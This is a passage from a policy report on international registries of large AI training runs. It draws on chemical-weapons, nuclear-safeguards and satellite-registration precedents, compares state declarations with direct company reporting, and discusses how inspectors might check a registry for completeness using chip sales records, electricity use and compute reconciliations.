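States' record of declaring on time is fairly good but not perfect. According to OPCW (2026), 72 states declared their 2025 activities by the deadline, including six that had nothing to declare. A year earlier, 76 had met the deadline. These counts can't be read as compliance rates, because many members have no chemical industry large enough to matter. A rate is available for Schedule 1, which covers the most dangerous chemicals. OPCW (2025) reports that 21 of the 24 states with Schedule 1 facilities met the October 2025 deadline for declaring the next year's plans, so one in eight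 missed it. None of these figures show whether the declarations were accurate.

National authorities can handle many sites. China declared 1,425 industrial facilities in March 2015, according to *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*, its report on carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Of these, 1,211 were in the least dangerous category. An AI registry with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have a few dozen entries worldwide, so the volume of paperwork is not a serious objection to this route.

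### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Its model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. A state that signs an agreement based on it accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful nuclear activities, including those it controls abroad.

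The state must also maintain a national system of accounting for the material. According to the IAEA, a national organisation would "lay the foundations for international safeguards". Each operator measures the material it holds, keeps records and sends them to its national authority. The authority then uses them to prepare the state's reports, as the IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) sets out.

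States send three main types of report, which IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* lists. One gives changes in the inventory, such as shipments, and is normally due within 30 days of the end of the month. Another lists what the operator found when it physically counted its stock. The last compares the two:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

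Suppose a fuel factory starts with 500 kilograms of enriched uranium, receives 200, ships 180 and counts 518 at the end. According to its records, it should have 520, so 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement errors might explain the gap, but the IAEA can ask the state for an explanation, and the state must then ask the factory. An operator can't easily hide a loss by falsifying one number, because the numbers would no longer add up.

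Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must be ready to examine particularly secret facility plans on the state's own premises, so that they don't have to leave the country. States can also exempt small quantities of nuclear material from the agency's checks. They can withdraw material from those checks for certain military uses, such as submarine fuel, if they first make an arrangement with the agency.

The original system counted nuclear material, so it gave the IAEA little information about places that had none. After inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, member states approved the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it also declares uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and research that uses no nuclear material. Most of these declarations are due each year by 15 May.

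The Additional Protocol requires states to declare research that they fund, authorise or control, but for some private research they need only make "every reasonable effort" to do so. The drafters understood that a government may not know what its companies are doing. US law goes further and makes it an offence for companies to wilfully withhold required reports from the government, according to the online federal regulations (eCFR). Companies do most frontier AI work, so a duty of reasonable effort would be far too weak for AI.

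The United States has nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA checks voluntarily, so its private operators have a lighter regime than those in Japan or Germany. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, says they must report as soon as their accounts suggest that material is missing. But in a notice about its paperwork, the NRC counted 256 licensees on the list of facilities eligible for IAEA checks, of which the IAEA had selected four. The leading AI states might well ask for similar treatment, and other countries would then open far more of their industry to outsiders than the two countries with the most to declare.

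If a report is late or wrong, the IAEA first asks the state to correct it. The agency warns in its guidance that poor or late declarations make its work considerably less efficient. Its Board of Governors can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

A government might unknowingly submit a false declaration, or at least claim to have done so. In 2004, as it prepared its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state institute had enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The scientists had not reported the work, and the government said it had not known about it. The IAEA Board called the failure a serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. The new declaration's broader questions seem to have prompted officials to look, which is a good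 reason to ask states about more than the items they already know how to count.

### Satellites

The Registration Convention of 1975 requires much less of states. A state that launches a satellite must enter it in a national registry and report it to the UN Secretary-General, who keeps a public register. The report must include the launching state, a registration number, the date and place of launch, the basic features of the orbit, and the satellite's general function.

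Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for its companies' space activities and must authorise and supervise them. A company therefore gives its satellite's details to its own government, often as a condition of a licence, and the government decides what to send to the UN. The launching states are liable to other countries for damage a satellite causes, even if a company owns it.

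The state has a lot of freedom over what it registers and when. It must provide the information "as soon as practicable", so it can register a satellite months after launch without clearly breaking the rule. For many years the United States described spy satellites in much the same general terms as weather or communications satellites. The UN doesn't inspect satellites or penalise states for vague entries. An AI registry with a field for a model's "general purpose" would get similarly vague answers.

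Even so, states have registered nearly nine in ten of the objects they have launched, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. That share is high for a system without penalties, but satellites are unusually hard to hide. Other countries can track them with radar and telescopes, and a state gains little by refusing to register what others can already see. A training run gives off no comparable signal, so the figure is weak evidence that states would register their runs as willingly.

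States argue about which of them should register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches a satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. A satellite can therefore have several launching states, which must agree on one to register it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state "procures" a launch when only a private company pays for it. A satellite may also change owners in orbit. In the early 2000s the Netherlands told the UN that it had jurisdiction over satellites that a Dutch company had acquired after launch, but that it was not a launching state and would not register them, though it did supply information about them.

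A company can also get around its own regulator by using another country's rocket. In 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission. Swarm later agreed to pay $900,000. An AI developer could similarly get around its regulator by renting chips abroad for a training run.

### An AI reporting chain

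A state could combine the best parts of these systems. Suppose Japan and several other countries have joined a registry with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a company wants to use 50,000 chips in Japan for the imaginary run of 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Training will start on 1 September 2028 and last 100 days. Japan has to make the declaration because it hosts the chips. The deadlines here are only an illustration.

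| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 July 2028 | Developer and data centre owner | Each files the plan with Japan's national authority |
| By 17 August | National authority | It checks the filings, removes protected details and declares the run |
| By 31 August | International body | It compares the declaration with others and sends any questions to Japan |
| Within 30 days of a question | National authority | It obtains an answer from the company and replies |
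| Within 15 days of a change | Developer, then national authority | They correct the filing and the declaration |
| By 9 January 2029 | Developer | It files the final figures, 30 days after training ends |
| By 8 February | National authority | It declares the final figures |

The filing would list the developer, the cluster, the planned FLOP, the dates and the legally responsible manager. The data centre owner should file separately, because it knows how many chips the developer has reserved and for how long. Similarly, in nuclear accounting, both the sender and the receiver report transfers of material. If a developer owned its chips, officials would have no second filing to compare with its own and would have to examine its records more closely.

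The national authority would then check whether the plan makes sense. The company says it will use 50,000 chips for 100 days. If the data centre reports that it has reserved them for 150 days, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same rate, and officials should ask what the other 50 days are for. The company might have a good reason, such as tests or post-training, but officials should hear it before they make the declaration on Japan's behalf.

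Next they would remove details that the international body doesn't need, such as the data centre's address. They could also replace the exact FLOP figure with a range, as is done for Schedule 3 chemicals, but the range would have to be narrow. A range of 10^26 to 10^27 would be consistent with anything from 58 to 579 days of training on this cluster, so it would be almost useless for checking. A range of 1 to 2 × 10^26 would narrow that to 58 to 116 days.

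Redaction also gives a government its easiest chance to conceal something. The treaty should therefore list what a state may remove, and the authority should keep the original filing. If the international body had doubts, its staff could read the original in Tokyo without taking a copy, much as IAEA inspectors do with sensitive plans. The Japanese law would need a clause permitting both the declaration and this access, like the one in the American law on chemical weapons.

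Once Japan makes the declaration, it is answerable to the other members for any mistake, and the company is answerable to Japan. If the company lied, Japan could say so in its defence, but it would still have to correct the declaration and explain why its officials hadn't noticed. The penalties must be large enough to give the company a reason to be honest. The maximum American penalty for failing to file about chemicals is $5,000, less than a fifth of the 2025 price of one H100 chip in MIRI's draft treaty.

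The international body would send its questions to the national authority. For example, it might notice that Malaysia had declared part of a run that another state had also declared, or that Japan had declared two runs on the same chips at the same time. The authority would pass the question to the company, check the reply, and send a correction if necessary. One drawback is that a question could take a month to reach a company engineer and come back answered. Whether companies should answer the international body directly is a separate choice.

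The thresholds for updating a declared training run need to be lower than those in the chemical rules. A chemical company doesn't have to update its plan if production rises by less than 20 per cent or the starting date moves by less than three months. For the imaginary run, 20 per cent is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold for a whole model, and three months is nearly the run's entire length. A better rule would require an update if the planned computation rose by 10 per cent or the dates moved by more than a week.

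Late declarations would also matter more for AI than for chemicals. A state may not declare a chemical plant's January 2026 output to the OPCW until the end of March 2027, but this does little harm because the plant will still be there. If an AI registry relied on annual reports, a run could go unreported until almost a year after the company had finished it. Even an advance declaration from Japan, if sent three weeks late, would arrive after a week of training. To keep the delay from hiding the run completely, the authority could issue the run's number automatically when the company filed, and the data centre could ask for that number before starting.

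### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a chemical plant, a training run can move between countries. A developer can stop it, save a checkpoint and continue elsewhere on the same day. If the company in the example trained for 60 days in Japan and 40 in Malaysia, Japan would still make the main declaration, but Japanese officials couldn't check the last 40 days. Both countries would have to report the transfer, as they would if the company shipped uranium. The comparison is imperfect because the company could keep a copy of the checkpoint in Japan and continue training both copies.

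Developers can also divide a run into parts. The American chemical rules allow the equivalent, because they apply the Schedule 2 threshold to each plant separately. A site with two plants that each make 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol doesn't have to file, although it makes 1.8 tonnes in total. This loophole may be tolerable for chemicals, because a second plant costs money and visitors can see it. But a developer can divide a run by changing a few settings, so an AI registry would have to use a cumulative threshold, as the EU does.

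Another part of the same rules would be worth copying. An American plant that exceeded a Schedule 2 threshold must keep filing for three calendar years afterward, even if it reports zero. If AI developers had the same duty, a company couldn't disappear from the registry after one large run, and each filing would give its national authority an occasion to ask about smaller runs.

The most serious difference is that training leaves nothing behind to weigh. The nearest equivalent to an account of nuclear material is an account of chip time. Over 100 days, the 50,000 chips provide 120 million chip-hours:

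120 million available − 115 million for the declared run − 3 million for repairs and idle time = 2 million unaccounted for

This gap is less than 2 per cent of the total, but at the usual rate it would be enough for about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run. The agency would have to decide whether to treat such a gap as a record-keeping error or a possible hidden run.

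Chip-hours cannot be recounted after they have been used, unlike the uranium in a fuel factory. Officials can only examine the logs, electricity bills and saved checkpoints from the training run, most of which the company produced or controlled. A national authority would therefore need access to these records during training, and a law requiring the company to keep them afterwards.

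## Should companies report to an international body directly or through their governments?

In the Japanese example, the developer files its plan with the government 45 days before training starts, and the government passes it to the international body 15 days before training starts. If the developer reported directly to the international body, the body would have the plan a month earlier and the government could not edit it first. But the body could not punish a developer that lied or sent nothing. States could also keep the records themselves and let an international body audit how well they do it.

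### The case for going through governments

Supporters of state declarations point out that treaties bind states, not companies. They also argue that only states can compel a company to report and punish it for lying, and that governments won't let companies send security-relevant facts abroad. If all of this is true, the information has to pass through governments.

States could agree by treaty to pass laws requiring companies to report directly to an international body. Each state would have to legislate, but its officials would not need to handle the reports. The EU has a similar system, in which developers notify the European Commission rather than 27 national governments, and the Commission can fine them. But EU members have given the Commission powers that they have not given to any UN agency, and the United States and China seem unlikely to give an international body similar powers.

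The best reason to involve states is enforcement, since an international organisation can't search an office or collect a fine unless a state lets it. But these powers only help if the state uses them, and a government may be reluctant to punish a company that it sees as a national champion. Penalties can also be weak. South Korea's fines for AI developers, for example, are very small.

The premise about secrecy is probably true, but secrecy would also limit what a state declares. A government that forbids a company to reveal where its cluster is would be unlikely to put the address in its own declaration. But if reports go through the government, an official decides what to leave out and can delete the address and pass on the rest, whereas a company afraid of breaking secrecy or export law might send nothing. The state route would probably produce more information about moderately sensitive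 facts, such as the planned size of a run.

The main drawbacks of reporting through governments are delay and filtering. An official who wanted to protect a company could hold back a declaration until training had finished, or accept an improbable FLOP estimate without questioning it, and the international body would see only what the government passed on. Some governments also lack the staff to do the job properly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, expect the United States and China to develop capable regulators, but think that smaller or less developed states could not create or maintain them. Such a state might still host a very large data centre.

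### The case for direct reports

Supporters of direct reporting can argue that an international body could collect better information by asking companies itself. There are few frontier developers, they know their own plans before any government does, and a single form would make their answers comparable. Many of them also work in several countries, while each government sees only the work done on its own territory.

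In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield expects international governance to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. So few companies would be easy for either an international office or national authorities to get to know, so the number doesn't favour either route. Direct reporting would have an advantage if the companies were spread over many countries that each needed an expert office, but most of them are in the United States and China.

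The argument about companies that work in several countries is better. When the British company in the earlier example trained its model in Malaysia, Malaysian officials could have counted the chips and British officials could have identified the owners, but only the company knew the whole plan from the start.

Companies that report directly to an international body face no penalty for leaving out embarrassing information unless a state imposes one. Direct reporting also misses projects that governments run themselves. A military laboratory won't report to an international body unless its government orders it to, and the report is then effectively a state declaration.

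### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Companies can already report directly to an international body on a voluntary basis. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its 2023 summit in Japan, and that December its ministers adopted a policy framework that included a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The G7 later wanted a way to monitor whether companies followed the code, so the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tested a reporting form in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025.

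A company answers every question on the form, attests that its answers are accurate, and sends them to the OECD, which publishes them in full. The company should repeat this at least once a year. The OECD's staff check that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that its links work, but they don't check whether the answers are true. If a company misses a year, ignores a request for more information, or turns out to have given false information, the OECD can remove it from the public list of participants, which is the only penalty the rules mention.

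The OECD's list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026 by 30 November.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Countries with the most reports | Japan 9, United States 7 | France 10, Japan 8, United States 7 |
| Large AI developers that reported | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, probably Google |
| Large AI developers that did not | Meta, xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Meta, xAI, Mistral, Amazon, all Chinese developers |

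The growth has come mostly from organisations that would never appear in a registry of frontier training runs. Those that reported in 2026 included RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a Korean preparatory school reported in both 2025 and 2026. The OECD wanted broader participation, so in May it launched a second version of the form, with a simpler layout for small firms and separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or only use them. According to OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations promised to complete it, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Neither had done so by the end of November, when Amazon's only report was 13 months old. At least nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again.

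The absence of Meta and Mistral is particularly surprising because both were on the task force that helped design the form, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an independent review of the first year, found that fewer than half of the task force's 17 organisations had reported.

Chinese developers appear to be ineligible to report under the Hiroshima framework, because a company must be in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose companies can't report, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. A treaty body could admit more countries, so this is a fault in the framework rather than in direct reporting.

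### What the reports contain

The form does not appear to ask about individual training runs. Its first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on risk assessment, security, public documentation, internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Bogen and colleagues describe the aim as a "bird's-eye view" of an organisation. Companies could write about particular models, but only one of the 24 reports in the review was mainly about models. Thirteen described company-wide practices, and ten mixed these with details about models.

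The OECD's reporting form is poorly suited to announcing a training run, even for a company that wants to do so. The reports are public, so the OECD forbids confidential or sensitive information in them. It may ask for unpublished supporting material, but it doesn't say that this could include training plans.

Reviewers have found the reports informative about general practices but weak on detail. The OECD's fairly positive review of the first 20 found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to assess and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave (OECD, 2025). Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted wide variation between the reports and attributed it partly to the unstructured form.

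Bogen and colleagues are more critical of the reports, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links to other documents, so a company could change what it appeared to have told the OECD by editing its own website. Most didn't distinguish clearly between what the company already did and what it planned to do, and few gave figures such as error rates. As critics of direct reporting would expect, some leading developers referred readers to their published policies and were vague about how these worked in practice, despite having the most staff to write a detailed answer.

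Publication was also slow. Every report for the second and third quarters of 2026 has the same publication date, 2 October. A company could have reported in June, started the hypothetical 100-day run the next day, and almost finished it by the time the public could read the report.

The framework's weaknesses are a fair argument against voluntary reports with open questions, but a much weaker one against a compulsory form that requires companies to state planned FLOP before training. Only states could make the OECD's form compulsory, which supports involving them. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each reported twice to an international organisation without any treaty, so leading American companies evidently don't object to direct reports in principle, at least when they can choose what to put in them.

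### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues want an international body to assess how governments regulate companies, rather than oversee the companies directly. Their International AI Organization would work with national regulators and companies to write minimum standards, then certify each state that had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Their plan, published seven months before the Beijing statement linked market access to an international audit, explains how such a link might work.

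The closest model is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it decides that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. China and the EU have related policies, so a country that neglects safety can lose access to several of the largest markets.

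For AI, certified states would refuse to import goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell that state advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring states to put these bans in their own law as a condition of certification. Normally, each state would prefer others to bear the cost of punishing a rule-breaker. With the bans already in law, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to act to avoid it.

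The standards could require national licences for frontier models, companies that train with large amounts of computation, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The example threshold for models is 10^24 FLOP, which regulators would adjust as algorithms improved. Before creating a model, a developer would have to tell its regulator about the training method, data and hardware. Data centres would account for the chips they bought and report customers that were training frontier models. Well-kept licence records would give the regulator a registry of models, companies and data centres.

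Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the international organisation might never see the registry entries. National regulators would act as a "firewall" that keeps companies' secrets from foreign officials. This makes the plan easier for governments to accept, but France, for example, would learn nothing about particular American training runs. They suggest that the organisation might track where AI chips are and who owns them, which would give it a partial international registry of its own.

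Small states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies. International staff would do the technical work, and the state would keep the power to punish. This would save money and might be more convincing than the state's own monitoring. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to lift inspections, because a sign saying the owner had checked the lift would not reassure many passengers.

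### Chips as the incentive

Belfield's International AI Agency, the other plan for monitoring national rules, would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes. In 2024 the network included the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and seven other countries, plus the EU's AI Office. The institutes would first test models together, and states would then agree on safeguards at AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance and, in the last stage, try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits. Belfield accepts that building such institutions might take years or decades.

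A separate Secure Chips Agreement would allow only states with certified rules to import the most advanced chips. This is easier to enforce than an import ban on products made with AI, because customs officers can find a crate of chips but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and that export control systems would need to adapt.

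The incentive would work poorly on the United States, home of the leading chip designer. China already faces American restrictions, so it would benefit from certification only if the United States agreed to lift them. A country that lost its certificate after buying 50,000 chips could keep training with them for several years, although it would gradually fall behind.

### Objections to certification

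The threat of lost trade may be too severe to use. If the auditors found that the United States had failed to regulate one of its companies, other members would have to stop importing a vast range of American products, so they would be under great pressure to excuse the failure. Aviation regulators face less of this pressure because they can ban one country's airlines without affecting the rest of its trade. Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key market left the scheme, other states might follow, and the compulsory bans could become optional. A scale of smaller penalties, starting with restrictions on new chip orders, would be more credible.

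Companies' secrets could also leak through the standards. To set a sensible compute threshold, the organisation has to know how efficient the best algorithms are, and that knowledge is valuable to competitors. Trager and colleagues reply that regulators can estimate efficiency from a model's training computation and test scores, without seeing the algorithms. The organisation could also restrict sensitive facts to a few trusted staff, as the IAEA does with national intelligence, or adopt a standard that a state recommends without asking for its reasons. Trager and colleagues admit that these measures would not fully solve the problem.

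In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could found the organisation and draw in others through trade. A small group could move faster and share secrets more easily, but excluded countries would have less reason to regard its standards as legitimate.

Similar schemes have an encouraging record, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft and engines must explain much of that improvement. The Financial Action Task Force, which audits countries' rules against money laundering, found that 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. That is good evidence that audits can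 lead states to change their laws, but not that criminals launder less money. An AI audit could similarly lead countries to adopt excellent rules while the registry itself remained poor. Trager and colleagues would therefore assess results as well as laws, as the task force also does.

### The three routes in four cases

The table assumes that the states concerned have joined the scheme and that direct reports are compulsory only if a state makes them so.

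| Case | State declaration | Direct report | Audited national registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative company and state | Arrives after national checks | Arrives sooner | Regulator knows; other states may see only the certificate |
| Company shielded by its state | Late, misleading or missing | Probably missing | Auditors might notice poor enforcement |
| Military project | Possible if the treaty covers it | None | Outside the plan by Trager and colleagues |
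| Developer in a foreign data centre | Works if states agree who declares | Complete if the company is willing | Host's regulator learns from the data centre |

A cooperative company in a cooperative state could use any of the routes. Direct reports would save time, while national checks would catch some mistakes before they spread to other countries' records. An audited registry would be enough for a government that only wanted to know that someone competent was monitoring training runs, but not for one that wanted to know about particular runs.

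Suppose instead that a government helps a company hide a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The government leaves the run out of its declaration, and the company has no reason to reveal it to an international body. Auditors have a somewhat better chance of finding it, because the licences that Trager and colleagues propose should create two records of the run, one from the developer and one from the data centre. If a data centre had reported frontier training and the regulator had no matching model licence, auditors could ask why. The government would have to suppress both records or make sure that nobody created them. But auditors mainly examine past activity, so the run might be over before they asked about it.

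For military projects, a state declaration is the only realistic route. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build under their direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They argue that private companies lead the field, that civilian rules are feasible now, and that arms control is slow and often fails. National law offers auditors little help. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that AI laws frequently exempt defence and national security, and that governments often regulate these fields through unpublished rules. Outsiders then can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. A military exemption could also cover commercial projects, since a government might be able to move a company's whole training run outside the scheme by giving the company a defence contract for its next model.

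Direct reporting would be simplest for the British developer in Malaysia if the company cooperated. If it didn't, the data centre's operator would be the best source. With 20,000 chips, the site would be about twenty times the size at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence, so the operator would have to tell the Malaysian regulator about the run. The United States also proposed reporting rules in 2024 for cloud providers with foreign customers. If those rules were in force and an American company owned the site, the US government might learn of the run before the British government did. All of this information would still have to reach Malaysia, which would declare the run as its host.

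A treaty could combine the speed of a direct report with the powers of a state. The developer would file with its government and, on the same day, send the international body the run's number and a digital fingerprint of the filing, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. The code would not reveal the run's size or location, but the international body would know that a filing existed and could ask the government for a declaration if none followed within 30 days. If the body's staff later read the original filing in the national authority's office, they could confirm that nobody had changed it. Some governments would object to revealing even the number of runs. The fingerprint would also be useless if a company and its government agreed not to file at all.

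## How could anyone tell whether a registry is complete?

Checking a registry means checking both that its entries are true (correctness) and that no required entries are missing (completeness). If a company and its government agree not to register a training run, the omission leaves the registry incomplete without making any of its entries false.

To check whether a registry is correct, an inspector can start from an entry. If Japan declares a run on 50,000 chips, the inspector can go to the data centre, count the chips and read the logs. This depends on access, as Iran shows. In November 2026 the IAEA could not confirm that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran had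 declared the year before.

Checking that a registry is complete is harder than checking its entries, because an unregistered run leaves inspectors with no site to visit and no figure to check. Measuring completeness requires knowing the true total from another source. Outsiders can count satellites in orbit, but nobody has a similar count of training runs.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but Iraq had left much of its nuclear weapons programme undeclared. In November 1991, a British minister told Parliament that the agency's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of material, yet Iraq had evaded its checks while trying to develop nuclear weapons (Hansard 1991).

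In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, blames the agency's methods. Inspectors assessed each facility separately and looked for undeclared production at declared sites, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. She thinks the law already allowed them to do more, because the drafters of the agency's model agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material a state reported.

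According to *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a Stanford paper, outsiders had suspected Iraq of pursuing nuclear weapons but had "grossly underestimated" the effort. When the IAEA began its search in 1991, it had no hard information about secret sites. National governments supplied the little information it did have, in edited form.

The agency then began Programme 93+2 at the end of 1993, under which it started to assess everything it knew about a country together. The Additional Protocol later gave it wider access. But Hans Blix, then its head, told member states that no system could give absolute assurance that a country had no undeclared activities. Critics have since argued that inspectors may follow up signs of secret work but may not go looking for them. Blix had already compared that approach to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

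A thorough search that finds nothing is still good evidence that there is nothing to find. In 2003 the IAEA found no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and it was right. But that search relied on powers from the UN Security Council that the leading AI states would never accept over themselves. Even in Iraq, some doubt remained after more than seven years of inspections. A document published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, lists questions about weapons design and foreign help that were still open in December 1998.

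### Records that could reveal a missing entry

A state could omit a training run on a cluster it had declared, or omit an entire cluster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state with something to hide will choose the easiest way to hide it. Inspectors would therefore need records of both the chips and how they are used.

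Manufacturers' sales records, or the registers of chip ownership that some advocates propose, could show how many chips entered a country, regardless of what it declared. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. These sources would probably undercount older chips, which changed hands before anyone kept such records, and smuggled ones.

Inspectors could also misjudge what the chips can do. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) compared estimates based on public specifications with published values based on measurement, using the H100 as the standard. The estimate was higher than the published value by 10.5 per cent for Nvidia's H200 and 74 per cent for AMD's MI300X, but 31 per cent lower for Huawei's Ascend 910B. A country with a mix of chips could therefore appear to have much more or less capacity than it has.

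Electricity records could reveal a large data centre that nobody had declared. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Most of those 500 will be used for something other than frontier training, so there would be many false alarms. Inspectors would also miss sites that generate their own power. The computation chips perform per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so after three years the same computing capacity would need only about a quarter of the power.

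A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes twice-yearly reports to the US government on each customer's total computation, which the provider would check against the chip-hours it had billed. This could expose a customer that had passed the registration threshold without registering. Converting chip-hours into computation requires an estimate of the share of peak speed the chips achieved, which is the likely source of error. The check would not work for a company that uses its own chips, because no provider bills it for them.

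**Satellite images** can show construction, and infrared images can show heat, but neither shows what a data centre's computers are doing. Baker and colleagues treat images as a way to choose sites for inspection. A data centre that looks like an ordinary factory might escape notice.

**People and intelligence.** The papers introducing GPT-4 and Google's Gemini name 287 and 1,254 contributors, and probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centres. Anyone involved in a hidden run of that size might report it or contradict a colleague in an interview. Silence would be much weaker evidence that no hidden run exists, since a government could use a small, carefully vetted team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Intelligence agencies don't need the other state's cooperation, but they can miss real programmes and report ones that don't exist. They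 underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, and in 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding it.

### A reconciliation with numbers

Suppose a state declares clusters with 200,000 H100s in total. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could perform this much computation in a year:

200,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

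The state also declares four training runs, which used 8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. That leaves 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 17 more runs of 10^26. Inspectors ask what the chips did for the rest of the year, and the companies provide records.

| Item | FLOP | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated capacity | 2.5 × 10^27 | 100% |
| Four declared training runs | 8 × 10^26 | 32% |
| Answering customers | 1.0 × 10^27 | 40% |
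| Research experiments and small runs | 3 × 10^26 | 12% |
| Repairs and idle time | 2 × 10^26 | 8% |
| Unexplained | 2 × 10^26 | 8% |

The unexplained part is large enough for two frontier runs of 10^26 FLOP, but small errors could also account for all of it. If the chips averaged 35 per cent of peak speed, their capacity would be about 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, less than the 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP already accounted for in the records. At 45 per cent, the unexplained part would grow to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

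Customer use is the hardest item to check. Inspectors could confirm from invoices that the companies had billed about 700 million chip-hours for it. They could not easily confirm how much arithmetic the chips did in those hours, because chips running models for customers often spend much of their time waiting for data. If these chips averaged 20 per cent of peak speed, they did only 5 × 10^26 FLOP for customers. The unexplained part would then rise to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, even though the invoices still covered all 700 million chip-hours. Inspectors should therefore reconcile chip-hours as well as FLOP.

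Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as customer use. A customer who rents chips may be training a model on them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, so part of a training run can look like a model answering customers. Inspectors could not simply read customers' questions to find out, because those are private.

Power readings might help to reveal training runs missing from a registry. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tries to recognise training from a facility's electricity use, but it relies on simulated data. Its detector would also flag small training runs that the rules allow.

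Inspectors would then compare the declared chips with the sales records. Suppose owners declared 200,000 H100s, but manufacturers delivered 212,000 to the country, of which owners have scrapped 3,000 and exported 2,000. That leaves 207,000, so 7,000 are missing from the declaration. Those 7,000 chips could perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, nine times the EU's threshold. They would draw only about 9 megawatts, so a search limited to data centres above 10 megawatts would miss them. They might also be in a warehouse, or spread among hundreds of small buyers who never had to declare them.

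Inspectors can use either gap to decide what to ask next, but neither proves that the state has broken the rules. An unexplained gap that grows every year would be more suspicious than one that stays the same.

### What is feasible, and when

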